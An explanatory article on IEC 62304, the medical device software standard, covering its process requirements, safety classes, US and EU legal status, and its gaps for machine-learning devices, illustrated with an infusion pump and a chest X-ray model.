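# IEC 62304, the medical device software standard, as a model for AI process standards

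## What IEC 62304 covers and how regulators use it

IEC 62304 is an international standard for the software in medical devices, such as the program that runs an infusion pump or an app that reads heart traces. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body made up of national committees, published it in 2006 and amended it in 2015. It sets out the work a manufacturer must do while developing and maintaining the software, including planning, writing requirements, testing, controlling changes and dealing with reported faults. It sets no numerical requirement for accuracy or failure rate. People who design rules for artificial intelligence (AI) cite it as a precedent for regulating how developers work when nobody can measure the product's safety well enough. How useful the precedent is depends on what the standard requires and how much regulators rely on it.

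IEC 62304 is a process standard, which means it specifies how a manufacturer must develop and maintain a product but not what results the product must achieve. A performance standard, such as EN 455-1, the European standard on holes in single-use medical gloves, specifies the results. A laboratory fills sample gloves with water and looks for leaks, and the batch passes or fails regardless of how the factory made it. Someone checking a device maker against IEC 62304 reads plans, requirements, test records and the history of changes. The standard requires testing, but the developer writes the requirements that the tests check, so a firm could satisfy every clause and still ship a program with a dangerous fault.

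### Why regulators turned to process

The best-known example used to argue for controlling the process is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). Earlier models had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam when the settings were wrong. The Therac-25 left much of that protection to software, and it reused code from the earlier machines, where the interlocks had masked the faults. One fault appeared only when an operator corrected an entry within a few seconds. The machine then fired a beam at X-ray strength without the metal target that should have been in its path. A single programmer had written the code and left very little documentation.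 After the manufacturer found that fault, a different one caused another overdose, which is why Leveson and Turner warned against blaming such accidents on individual bugs.

In its guidance for device makers, *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported on 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. It attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those 242 cases (79%), the defect came from a software change made after the product was already on the market. The second figure matters more for the design of a standard, because a rule that covered only the first release would have missed about four in five of the software recalls.

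The FDA also explained why it would not rely on testing finished software alone. Most software problems come from mistakes in design and development, because manufacturing a program means copying it, and a copy is easy to check. Programs also branch, running different commands depending on the input. Thirty independent yes-or-no branches give more than a billion possible paths, far more than any team could test, and a defect on a rare path may stay hidden until long after the device is on sale. A small change in one part of a program can cause serious problems in another. The agency thinks software needs more control than hardware, though managers tend to think it needs less because it is so easy to change. The FDA concluded that developers cannot "test quality into" code after writing it and have to combine testing with reviews, inspections and a documented development process.

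This is a good argument that testing is not enough, but weaker evidence that a documented process prevents the failures testing misses. The FDA called validation and good engineering practice a principal means of avoiding such recalls, but it did not compare firms that followed them with firms that did not. Most of the recall period also falls before June 1997, when the US regulation requiring software validation took effect, so the figures mainly describe the problem before that regulation applied.

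### Origins, scope and companion standards

IEC 62304 derives from ISO/IEC 12207, a general standard from 1995 that divides the life of any software, from purchase and supply to retirement, into named processes. In 2001 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US body, adapted that scheme for device makers in a standard called SW68, which became the starting point for the international text. A joint working group of the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote IEC 62304, and all 23 ISO members that voted approved it, according to the foreword of the standard, *Medical device software* (2006). An annex maps its clauses to ISO/IEC 12207.

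The standard has five processes. Development runs from planning and requirements through design, coding and testing to release. Maintenance covers everything after release, and the developer must analyze each modification before making it. Risk management links the software to the ways the device could hurt someone, and has its own clause on changes. Configuration management tracks which version of each part belongs to which release. Problem resolution covers handling fault reports and looking for trends in them. The standard doesn't commit developers to one way of working, and the guidance in its annexes allows them to build the software in a single pass or in repeated increments. The safety class, a grade from A to C based on the harm a failure could cause, determines how much of the work is compulsory.

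The 2015 amendment kept this structure. Its main addition is a clause on legacy software, which is software lawfully on sale whose maker lacks evidence of having followed the standard. The maker assesses the risks, compares its existing records with the standard's requirements, and closes the gaps that matter for safety, but does not have to recreate years of missing paperwork. The amendment also added a diagram for assigning the safety class. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, treats the consolidated 2015 text as the current version; a second edition is in draft.

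The IEC says IEC 62304 does not cover validation and final release of the device, "even when the medical device consists entirely of software". For anyone who wants to copy it, this omission is at least as important as what the standard covers. Verification checks whether the output of each stage of development meets the requirements for that stage, while validation checks whether the specifications fit users' needs and the product's purpose. If a program calculates insulin doses exactly as specified, but the specification contains a formula that is wrong for children, the program would pass verification. Validation is meant to catch that error, and IEC 62304 leaves validation to other standards.

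ISO 13485, the standard for a manufacturer's quality management system, covers company-wide procedures for matters such as design, purchasing, complaints and records. Its clause on design and development includes validation of the finished device. IEC 62304 is written for manufacturers with a quality system of this kind, and has a checklist for small companies without a certified one.

ISO 14971 covers risk management for the whole device, including how to identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to apply ISO 14971 and adds risk management requirements specific to software. The third companion, IEC 82304-1, is a product standard for health software sold without dedicated hardware, and it does include validation. Its scope extends beyond medical devices, and according to the Johner Institute, it aims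 to address health software that is neither a medical device nor part of one.

### Legal force in the United States

No US regulation requires device makers to follow IEC 62304. The FDA explained in *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) that a standard becomes mandatory only when a regulation incorporates it. ISO 13485 became mandatory on February 2, 2026, when the FDA's revised quality regulation took effect with ISO 13485 as its core. Manufacturers in the United States must therefore legally run a controlled design process, but they may use an approach other than IEC 62304 for the software.

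Device makers have an incentive to choose IEC 62304 because the FDA recognizes it. Under a law that Congress passed in 1997 and later amended, the FDA recognizes consensus standards that it considers suitable for meeting its requirements. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, gives IEC 62304's record number as 13-79 and the recognized version as the 2006 edition with the 2015 amendment. A maker that applies to sell a device can submit a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that it has met the standard without deviation.

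The maker may base the declaration on its own work, without an outside auditor. It does not have to submit the supporting data, but it must keep the records, and the FDA can request the data or inspect the records. Falsifying a declaration is a prohibited act, and a device that does not conform to its declaration is legally adulterated.

A declaration of conformity to IEC 62304 saves the maker a fairly modest amount of paperwork. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lists ten kinds of software documentation, and a declaration can replace one of them, the account of the maker's development, configuration management and maintenance practices. Without a declaration, the maker has to summarize its procedures, including its coding standards and how it handles changes and links requirements to tests and risk controls. For higher-risk software, it must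 also supply the documents that put its configuration and maintenance plans into practice. The declaration only has to cover particular clauses, chiefly those on development planning, maintenance and configuration management, partly because the FDA sorts software into two documentation levels of its own instead of the standard's three safety classes.

The maker must still submit the rest of the documentation, including its risk management file, the software requirements, an architecture diagram, test results, and a list of known defects it has decided not to fix, with reasons. The FDA accepts a declaration of conformity as evidence about the process, but it also requires evidence about the product. Its 2018 guidance warns that conformity to standards generally satisfies only a portion of a submission and may not be a sufficient basis for a decision. US practice therefore does not support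 citing IEC 62304 as a case of a regulator accepting good process in place of demonstrated safety.

### Legal force in Europe

European law gives standards a stronger effect, but only if they complete a set procedure. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write or revise a standard. For medical devices these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, which received the current request in April 2021. The Commission then assesses with them whether the standard meets the request and, if it does, publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, a device that conforms to the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, though no others. A standard that has completed this procedure is called a harmonised standard. It remains voluntary, but a maker that departs from it has to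 show by other means that its device meets the law. The EU's AI Act uses the same mechanism, and EN 18286, on quality management, is one of the standards written to support it.

EN 62304, the European edition of IEC 62304, had this status under the old device directives. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced the main directives on May 26, 2021, and the old listings did not carry over. Many guides for manufacturers miss this. Chen (2026), for example, wrongly describes the standard as "required under the EU MDR as a harmonized standard". Harmonised standards are not compulsory, and the Johner Institute notes that the current version of this one has not yet been harmonised.

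The Official Journal's list of standards for the Regulation does not include EN 62304, which supports the Johner Institute's account. The list is the annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021). By April 2025 it had 32 entries, including ISO 13485, ISO 14971 and the glove standard EN 455-1. Four further amendments brought it to 65 entries, the last through the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026) in June 2026, but none added EN 62304. A European Commission draft of July 2026 would add seven more entries, on subjects from condoms to surgical lasers, but not EN 62304.

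The omission probably reflects a backlog more than any doubt about the standard. Casus Consulting, which tracks the list, counted only 48 of 277 requested standards as harmonised in January 2026. EN 60601-1, the basic safety standard for medical electrical equipment, was not harmonised until June 2026, five years after the Regulation began to apply.

In the meantime, IEC 62304 still matters in Europe because the Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software in accordance with the state of the art, taking into account the principles of the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. The Johner Institute regards IEC 62304 as representing that state of the art even without harmonisation. A manufacturer can therefore use the standard to argue to a notified body, one of the organizations that certify higher-risk devices, that its process is sound. The manufacturer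 has to make that argument itself because following the standard does not give it a presumption of conformity.

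## How safety classes set the work a developer must do

A manufacturer following IEC 62304 must first assign its software a safety class. Class C requires the most work, and unclassified software counts as class C.

For example, an infusion pump might deliver an opioid painkiller, using software to calculate how fast the motor should push the drug. A doctor prescribes 0.02 mg per kilogram of body weight per hour, so a 70 kg patient needs 1.4 mg an hour. The solution contains 1 mg per mL, so the correct rate is 1.4 mL an hour. If a fault in the calculation misplaces the decimal point, the pump delivers 14 mL an hour, and the patient could stop breathing.

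### Assigning the class

The IEC's 2015 amendment contains the current procedure. The manufacturer applies it to the whole software system and assumes the worst case:

1. Can the software contribute to a hazardous situation, meaning a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard? If not, the software is class A.
2. If it can, is the risk still unacceptable after counting the risk controls outside the software? If not, the software is class A.
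3. If the risk is unacceptable, how severe is the possible injury? Death or serious injury means class C, and anything less means class B.

A serious injury is one that threatens life, permanently impairs the body, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent impairment. Controls outside the software can be hardware, an independent software system or a healthcare procedure, such as a nurse checking the rate before an infusion starts.

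With no such control, the pump's software is class C. Suppose the manufacturer fits a motor that cannot push more than 2 mL an hour, whatever the software commands. The amendment allows the manufacturer to classify the software again. If the risk analysis finds that 2 mL an hour would make even the lightest intended patient drowsy and sick but would not cause serious injury, the software is class B if the manufacturer considers that risk unacceptable. Otherwise, the overdose no longer keeps the software out of class A. But a software fault could also stop the motor and leave the patient in pain, which a speed limit does not prevent. If the manufacturer considers that risk unacceptable, the software is class B whatever it decides about the overdose. If the drug instead maintained the patient's blood pressure, an interruption could kill, and the software would stay in class C despite the new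 motor.

A limit written into the software would not have lowered the class. The Johner Institute explains that having one part of a program monitor another can reduce the risk, but only a control outside the software system changes the classification. A second program running on its own hardware would count. Kaestner, who belonged to the working group that wrote the amended text, says in *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* that the software's benefits don't lower the class either.

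The procedure therefore gives developers a reason to add the kind of hardware protection that the Therac-25 lacked. Makers of standalone software have fewer options. The Johner Institute thinks external controls do not work for such software at all. That seems too strong, since its own examples include a user who checks the values.

The second question leaves a lot to the manufacturer. The amendment refers to ISO 14971 for the meaning of acceptable risk, but that standard sets no acceptable level, according to the scope clause in Standards Malaysia's national edition, *Medical devices* (2009). Two firms with identical pumps could therefore assign their software different safety classes.

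The Johner Institute objects that, read literally, the wording would allow only class A software to be sold, because regulators do not generally allow devices with unacceptable risks on the market. The sensible reading is that the question concerns the risk before the manufacturer counts any control inside the software. Those controls can later make the risk acceptable without changing the class.

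### Why the software counts as certain to fail

When a manufacturer assigns the class, it must set the probability of a software failure to 1. The 2006 edition explained that nobody agreed on how to estimate this probability with traditional statistics. A motor's maker can count how often its motors wear out. The IEC's guidance on applying ISO 14971 to software points out that software does not wear out, and recommends judging most risks from software faults on severity alone. The pump's decimal-point fault would be in every copy from the first day and appear whenever someone entered the numbers that trigger it. Without the rule, a manufacturer could justify class A by claiming a low failure rate that no one could check.

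Some manufacturers wrongly assume a 100% probability of software failure throughout their risk analysis, which makes almost every software risk look unacceptable. The standard's 2006 wording made this misreading easy because it did not clearly limit the purpose of the assumption. Georg Heidenreich, a German standards expert who followed the drafting discussions, told the Johner Institute that the assumption was for "the safety classification only". The amended text makes this explicit, but the institute finds that manufacturers tend to overlook the explanation and that some auditors still rely on the old sentence.

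The other mistake is to treat certain failure as certain harm. Risk analysts split the probability of harm into P1, the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2, the probability that the situation then causes harm:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

Setting the probability of failure to 1 determines only one part of P1. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* illustrates this with a program that recommends one of five drugs, where 1% of patients are allergic to drug A. In the example, the program always fails. If it then always picks drug A, P1 is 1 and P2 is 0.01, so 1% of patients are harmed. If it picks at random, P1 falls to 0.2 and the probability of harm to 0.2%. A manufacturer can use this reasoning to classify its software if it has good grounds for believing that the failure would be random.

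Outside classification, specialists disagree about how well anyone can estimate the probability of software failure. The Johner Institute thinks a manufacturer can assume at most one failure in 100 uses for new software that it has developed properly and tested with nearly complete code coverage. Kaestner considers such estimates nearly impossible and relies on engineering judgment about how much each control helps. The institute concedes that published defect rates do not prove how reliable a particular product is, so its figure is also a judgment.

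### Tasks for each class

The summary below covers the main tasks and follows the clause-by-clause list in SoftwareCPR's *FDA-62304 Summary Comparison Training Aide* (2016), a consultancy's guide to the amended standard. It also matches the class labels that the IEC changed in 2015.

| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a development plan and software requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan the standards, methods and tools for development | No | No | Yes |
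| Plan how to avoid common programming defects | No | Yes | Yes |
| Analyze how the software could contribute to hazardous situations, then add and verify controls | No | Yes | Yes |
| Include risk controls in the software requirements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Design the architecture and specify requirements for SOUP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Identify the segregation needed for risk control | No | No | Yes |
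| Divide the software into units | No | Yes | Yes |
| Document a detailed design for each unit and its interfaces | No | No | Yes |
| Write the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verify each unit | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apply additional acceptance criteria to units | No | No | Yes |
| Test the integrated parts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test the whole system against its requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| List known defects at release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
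| Evaluate those defects before release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maintain the software, control its versions and resolve problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SOUP, or software of unknown provenance, means ready-made components and old code without adequate records. A software unit is the smallest part into which the developer divides the program.

Most of the difference in required work is between classes A and B. The original text exempted class A software even from system testing, but the amendment removed that exemption. If the pump moves from class C to B, its manufacturer no longer has to write the detailed design documents or do a few other tasks, but must still do unit verification and integration testing.

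A lower class may save even less work in practice. SoftwareCPR notes that the FDA's validation guidance essentially calls for every element of validation at any risk level, although the rigor can vary. The Johner Institute thinks arguing over whether software is class B or C can take more time than the lower class saves. It recommends developing all software professionally, which it expects to satisfy class C anyway, and describes the standard as setting "the lower limit of non-professionalism". The class also doesn't measure how safe the product is. Kaestner describes the link between more rigorous development and safer software as an assumption.

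### Following one hazard through development

Risk management runs alongside development from the start. The standard also requires traceability, which means recorded links from each hazard to a risk control, a requirement and a test.

For the class B pump, the chain might start with a hazardous situation in the risk management file in which the patient receives the painkiller too fast. The team looks for software causes and identifies the misplaced decimal point in the unit that calculates the rate. The motor limits the overdose, but the remaining risk is unacceptable, so the team adds a software control, a second routine that works backward from the calculated rate to the dose and compares it with the prescription.

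The team then writes a software requirement: if the two doses differ by more than 5%, the pump shall not start and shall sound an alarm. Before anyone relies on the requirement, a reviewer checks that it is unambiguous and testable and implements the risk control.

The unit test covers the checking routine alone. For a prescription that needs 1.4 mL an hour, the routine must accept 1.46 (about 4% too high) and reject 1.48 (about 6% too high). The system test uses the complete software on the pump. The tester forces the calculated rate to 14 mL an hour, presses start, and confirms that the motor stays still and the alarm sounds. The IEC requires a record of the procedure, the result and any anomalies, the software version, the test configuration and tools, the date and the tester's name, so that someone else can repeat the test.

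An assessor can follow these links in either direction to find a hazard without a control or a requirement without a test, but the links don't show that 5% was the right threshold.

The Johner Institute thinks the clause on software requirements is badly constructed. Its list of things to specify includes data definitions and databases, which usually belong in the architecture, and it mixes up functional requirements, performance and the runtime environment. The institute reports from its consulting work that some manufacturers, including large ones, write one set of requirements for auditors and another for developers, but it doesn't say how many. Where this happens, it defeats the purpose of a process standard, because the auditor isn't reading the documents the developers worked from.

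The institute also objects to the detailed-design clause, which would have applied if the pump had stayed in class C. The institute defines design as dividing something into components and describing their interfaces, but a software unit is by definition something the manufacturer does not divide further. The objection to the terminology is fair, but the requirement still makes sense. The amended text calls for enough detail to implement the unit correctly, which for the dose calculation could include the formula, the units of measurement, the rounding rule and the response to a weight of zero. Kaestner accepts structured comments in the source code as a record of this detail and describes the aim as making developers think before they start coding.

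A manufacturer may release software with known defects, but must evaluate them first if the software is class B or C. Kaestner's examples of defects that may be tolerable are typing errors, misaligned graphics and bugs with an acceptable workaround.

### Changes after release

The IEC considers maintenance as important as development, which fits the FDA's recall figures. Suppose a nurse reports that the pump rejected a correct prescription for a 37 kg patient. The software rounds the correct rate of 0.74 mL an hour to 0.7, which is more than 5% too low, so the checking routine blocks the infusion.

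The problem resolution process starts with a written report. The manufacturer investigates it, informs anyone who needs to know and checks whether similar reports form a trend. The manufacturer may reject a report as a misunderstanding, but this one describes a real fault, so the team requests a change.

The team could widen the tolerance to 10%, which would stop the false alarms but let larger dosing errors through, or it could round the rate more finely. The risk management process requires the team to analyze how each option would affect safety before choosing one. Configuration management requires an approved change request and a record of which version of each part goes into the new release. Under the maintenance process, the team repeats the development activities that the change affects and tests whether the change has broken anything.

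The maintenance and problem resolution processes both have requirements for problem reports, and the Johner Institute says many manufacturers cannot tell which process should handle a given report. Only a non-binding annex explains how the two processes are meant to differ.

### Segregation and SOUP

If the pump had no motor limit, all its software would be class C by default, including the part that displays the battery level. A manufacturer can put a part in a lower class if it documents why a fault there cannot affect the more critical parts. If the battery display shared memory with the dose calculation, the manufacturer could not justify a lower class, because a fault in the display could overwrite the rate. The IEC gives separate processors with no shared resources as an example of effective segregation, and accepts other methods if the architecture can ensure that they work. The system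 as a whole would stay in class C even if the display were in a lower class. When a manufacturer applies the standard to several parts as a group, it must do the work required for the highest class among them or document its reasons for doing less.

The pump probably also runs on an operating system and uses a mathematics library, both of which other companies wrote for general use. These are SOUP (software of unknown provenance), but a manufacturer cannot declare an entire medical software system to be SOUP.

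Every manufacturer must record the name, supplier and exact version of each SOUP component. For class B and C software, the manufacturer must also specify what the component has to do and what hardware and software it needs to work. If a failure of the component could contribute to a hazardous situation, the manufacturer must at least review any defect list the supplier published for that version. A list for the mathematics library might include a rounding error in very small numbers, and the pump's team would have to work out whether the error could change the dose. The maintenance plan must also cover the supplier's updates and patches, and what to do when support ends.

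These duties let manufacturers use components whose development they never saw. However, reviewing a supplier's defect list cannot reveal defects that the supplier has not found or has not published.

### How assessors judge conformity

An assessor inspects the required documents, including the risk management file, and assesses whether the manufacturer carried out the processes required for the software's safety class. The assessor may work for the manufacturer or for an outside body. The manufacturer can skip requirements that apply only "as appropriate" if it documents a justification.

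IEC 62304 does not prescribe document names or formats, or which department does the work. A team can keep its unit tests and their results beside the source code, and Kaestner thinks an existing ticket system may be enough to link unit designs to tests.

RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, a textbook for regulatory professionals, explains that the standard does not require a waterfall, in which a team finishes each stage before starting the next, although the order of its clauses seems to suggest one. The pump's team could write, build and test the dose calculation in one short cycle and the alarms in the next, as long as the records for the release are complete.

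The manufacturer also decides how large a software unit is. One firm could divide the pump's software into ten large units and another into 500 small ones. Both could conform, although the second would have to verify the code in much finer detail.

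## What the standard misses in machine learning

IEC 62304 assumes that people write a program's instructions, so a reviewer can compare them with a design. In machine learning, developers instead write a training program that adjusts a model's weights, often millions of numbers, until the model gives mostly correct answers on example data. The weights determine what the model does, but nobody wrote them or can read them as instructions.

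Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a program that flags chest X-rays for possible lung cancer. Its team takes a neural network that another company trained on everyday photographs and trains it further on X-rays that radiologists at three hospitals labeled. A missed cancer could delay treatment until it is too late, so the software is class C unless a control outside the software makes the risk acceptable.

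### Steps that still work

Much of the product is ordinary code that opens the image file, resizes the picture, passes it to the model and displays the result. For each of these units, the team can write a detailed design and run tests. A unit test would catch a fault that displayed one patient's result under another's name.

Version control also works, because the team can number each version of the weights file and record which release contains it. In Jama Software's webinar on the planned revision, *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Kaestner explains that manufacturers must control whatever they need to recreate the software. For a trained model, that would logically include the training images, their labels and the training settings.

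The problem resolution process also applies, although the fix may be different. If a hospital reports three missed tumors near the collarbone, the team must investigate and look for a trend. With the infusion pump, the team would trace the problem to a faulty calculation that a programmer could correct. Here the team might find only that few training images had tumors in that position, and it would have to collect more of those images and retrain the model.

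### Weights have no design to review

Class C requires a detailed design. The team could describe the network's layers and input format, but the same description would fit the untrained network, which could not detect any cancers. A reviewer could not use it to find out why the model misses tumors near the collarbone.

Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen (2024), in *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU*, accept that code reviews may not fully assess a machine learning model. They recommend adding regular peer reviews of its architecture, training data and validation. These reviews can find mistakes in how the team built the model, but they do not reveal the rule it learned.

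IEC 62304 does not cover the program used to train a model. The standard applies to software that is a medical device or part of one, and NSF's *Challenges at the Intersection of Medical Device Software and Machine Learning* points out that training software is neither. If a bug in the training program put X-rays of the same patients in both the training set and the test set, the model would score too well in testing, and a review of the device's own code would not find the bug.

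NSF, which advises device makers, also objects to the common practice of experimenting informally and starting formal records once a prototype works. This practice is acceptable for conventional software because a reviewer can understand the finished product. For a trained model, NSF wants records of the experiments, including how the team chose and processed the data, which architectures it tried and how it tuned the settings.

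ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) describes 33 life cycle processes for AI systems in general. In *Addressing the AI-enabled Medical Device Software Development Life Cycle*, Cepeda-Zapata, Janjua and colleagues tried to fit it into IEC 62304. Both standards derive from ISO/IEC 12207, so the researchers used it to match their clauses. Published tables linked IEC 62304 to the 2008 edition of ISO/IEC 12207, and the 2008 edition to the 2017 edition, but the researchers had to make their own table to link the 2017 edition to ISO/IEC 5338. They then compared keywords by hand to place the tasks that exist only for AI.

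Of the 33 processes, 15 matched some part of IEC 62304's development process. The other 18 included all three AI-specific processes: data engineering, knowledge acquisition and continuous validation. The researchers added data engineering as a new activity before coding, and put algorithm selection, model training and model evaluation under the implementation of software units. They found no AI-specific task or guideline to add for architecture and detailed design. A manufacturer that follows the combined process would therefore have better records of how it trained the model, but would still have no design to check the weights against.

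The Dundalk work compares documents, and the researchers leave its use in real projects to later studies. Granlund and his coauthors come closer to practice. They present a life cycle that Solita, the Finnish company where Granlund works, adapted from ISO/IEC 5338 and from its experience with a machine-learning product called Oravizio. The seven stages are feasibility research, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, and retirement. They report that the model streamlined development and helped teams identify risks specific to AI. They did not formally evaluate it and give no figures, so although the article shows that a company can work this way, it does not show that the company's devices are safer as a result.

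### Training data has no process of its own

IEC 62304 has no process for choosing, labeling or checking training data. Suppose a manufacturer trains a model to detect tumors using X-rays from three hospitals, one of which uses a portable machine for its sickest patients, who are more likely to have cancer. The model might learn to recognize images from that machine instead of tumors. The manufacturer could have every record the standard requires and still miss the problem.

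IEC PAS 63621:2026 addresses this gap by specifying how to manage the data behind AI in medical devices. BSI, the British standards body, describes its six stages: data requirements, planning, acquisition, development, provisioning and decommissioning. For the X-ray program, the team would first have to decide which patients and machines the images should represent, and whether a biopsy or a radiologist's opinion determines that an image shows cancer. It would then collect, label and clean the images and supply them for training and testing. The development stage is a continuing cycle, because data that suited the product at launch may no longer match its patients a few years later.

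The manufacturer also has to define a data quality model, meaning the characteristics, such as accuracy and completeness, it will use to judge a dataset. The specification adds requirements for supervised learning, the method used here, in which a model learns from labeled examples. But it is deliberately high-level and refers readers to other standards for detailed measures. The manufacturer still has to decide how many radiologists must label each image and how much disagreement is acceptable.

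### A pretrained model may have no useful defect list

The network trained on photographs is SOUP, so the team has to review any defect list its supplier publishes. Such a list can name the particular functions in a mathematics library that give wrong results. But the supplier of an image network cannot list every picture the network would misread, and may never have tested it on X-rays.

Further training also changes the supplier's weights, so a defect list for the original network may not apply to the version in the product. Recording the network's origin is still useful, for example if the supplier later withdraws the network because of a fault in its training data. But the manufacturer has to rely mainly on tests of the finished model for evidence of safety.

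### What a test result proves

The team could write a software requirement that the program must detect at least 90% of lung cancers. To test it, the team collects 400 X-rays from patients with confirmed cancer, none of whom appear in the training data, and the program flags 380:

sensitivity = 380 ÷ 400 = 95%

A different sample of 400 would have given a slightly different result. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, runs from about 92.4% to 96.7%. If the team repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity. The whole interval lies above 90%, so the program passes.

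Suppose that only 20 of the 400 patients were under 40, and the program found 19 of their cancers. The sensitivity is again 95%, but the interval runs from about 76% to 99%, so the program could be missing almost one in four cancers in younger patients. To measure sensitivity in that group as precisely as in the whole sample, the team would need about 400 cancers from patients under 40, which may be hard to find.

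The interval also accounts only for chance variation in which X-rays were sampled. If all 400 came from the three hospitals that supplied the training data, the result might not hold at a fourth. Sensitivity does not measure false alarms either. A program that flagged every X-ray would detect 100% of cancers, so the manufacturer needs a separate requirement that limits false alarms in healthy patients.

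IEC 62304 sets no minimum number of patients for tests of machine-learning devices and does not require separate results for subgroups. IEC 63450, a standard on such testing, is still a draft. DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) was open for public comment in Germany until September 24, 2026.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) would help with subgroups. According to the Johner Institute, it covers testing performance in groups of patients and how the manufacturer collected and labeled its data. The FDA published the draft in January 2025. In July 2026 the agency's website still marked it "Draft" and "Not for implementation", and the Johner Institute's November 2026 overview still described it as a draft. The final version is on the FDA's "B-List", the lower-priority part of its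 guidance agenda.

### Finding the causes of a missed cancer

The infusion pump's team could trace an overdose back to a misplaced decimal point. For the X-ray program, the hazardous situation might be a doctor trusting an incorrect "no cancer" result. The causes could include mislabeled images, too few images of some patients, or overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't apply elsewhere. Doctors coming to trust the program too much could also be a cause, and no test of the software would reveal it.

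ISO/TS 24971-2:2026, published in June 2026, helps manufacturers look for such causes. It explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning without changing that standard's requirements. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) describes the table of 15 groups of hazards and possible controls as the specification's most useful part. The specification's advice on acceptance criteria is also relevant to the 90% requirement. In ISO's 2025 final draft, the manufacturer sets these criteria at the start of development, which prevents a team from choosing a threshold to fit a disappointing result.

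The specification requires the most work in the risk management plan. If performance after release matters for safety, the plan should now state what will trigger retraining, when the manufacturer will return to an earlier model, and how often it will check for drift, a change over time in the data or in the model's performance. The plan should also cover version control for the training and test data. According to NSF, the specification mentions sample sizes, the reliability of labels and the thresholds for drift but does not explain how to set them. The X-ray team would therefore need another way to justify its sample of 400 cancers.

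The specification excludes large language models and generative AI. NSF calls this boundary "conceptually leaky" because these are also machine-learning models, and a manufacturer can use one as a classifier. If the X-ray team had built its program on such a model, it would have had to decide whether the specification applied and justify the decision in its risk file.

### Retraining can change every result

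When a team changes a rounding rule in a pump's software, it can work out which parts of the program use the result and concentrate its tests there. Retraining a model that reads X-rays can change all its weights at once, so its answer for any X-ray might change.

Suppose the team adds images from two more hospitals and retrains the model. On the same 400 cancers, the new version finds 384, four more than the old one. It could have found 14 cancers that the old version missed while missing 10 that the old version found. If those 10 patients had something in common, such as a pacemaker, the team would need to know before release. IEC 62304 requires tests for unwanted effects of a change, but with a retrained model the team cannot limit those tests to one part of the software. Granlund and his coauthors add that the test data may need revising when new data goes into training.

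Performance can also fall when nobody changes the software. A hospital might buy a new X-ray machine whose images look slightly different, or start sending patients for X-rays at an earlier stage of disease. IEC 62304's maintenance process would cover a reported problem, but a gradual rise in missed cancers is easy to overlook. The manufacturer needs to monitor the images and, where it can, find out later which patients had cancer.

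In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. A manufacturer that plans to retrain a model can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, and the FDA authorizes the planned changes together with the device. The plan describes what the manufacturer will modify and how it will assess the modifications, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and issued final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

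The X-ray manufacturer's plan might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, but no change to the intended use. It could require testing on 400 confirmed cancers that the team had not used to test earlier versions, a confidence interval entirely above 90%, and a review of every cancer that the old model found and the new one missed. If a retrained model failed, the old one would stay in use. To write such a plan, the manufacturer must know what it wants to change, because the plan does not cover changes it did not foresee. It must also have a supply of new test data and commit to pass marks before seeing the results.

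In June 2026, the FDA created a device class for radiology software that measures or outlines features in images and comes with such a plan. Later manufacturers can cite this class in their own applications. The X-ray program flags disease rather than measuring it, so it may not qualify. Other countries may follow the US approach. IMDRF, a forum of medical device regulators, consulted on common principles for these plans in late 2025 and received 143 comments, according to its *Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning Working Group Update* (2026).

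### The second edition leaves most of these gaps open

The IEC has been trying to replace the first edition of IEC 62304 for years. It put a draft to a vote in late 2019 and a third version, *Health software* (2021), in early 2021. The Johner Institute reports that the project's status changed to "withdrawn" around the end of 2021. Kaestner, who is working on the new edition, says the attempt stalled because key stakeholders could not agree. It produced a short design specification, which the drafters now try to follow closely so that the project does not stop again.

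The new committee draft was circulated in 2025 and received just under 1,500 comments. In Kaestner and Furlong's *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, Kaestner guesses that if three people discussed each comment for five minutes, they would spend a combined 47 working days.

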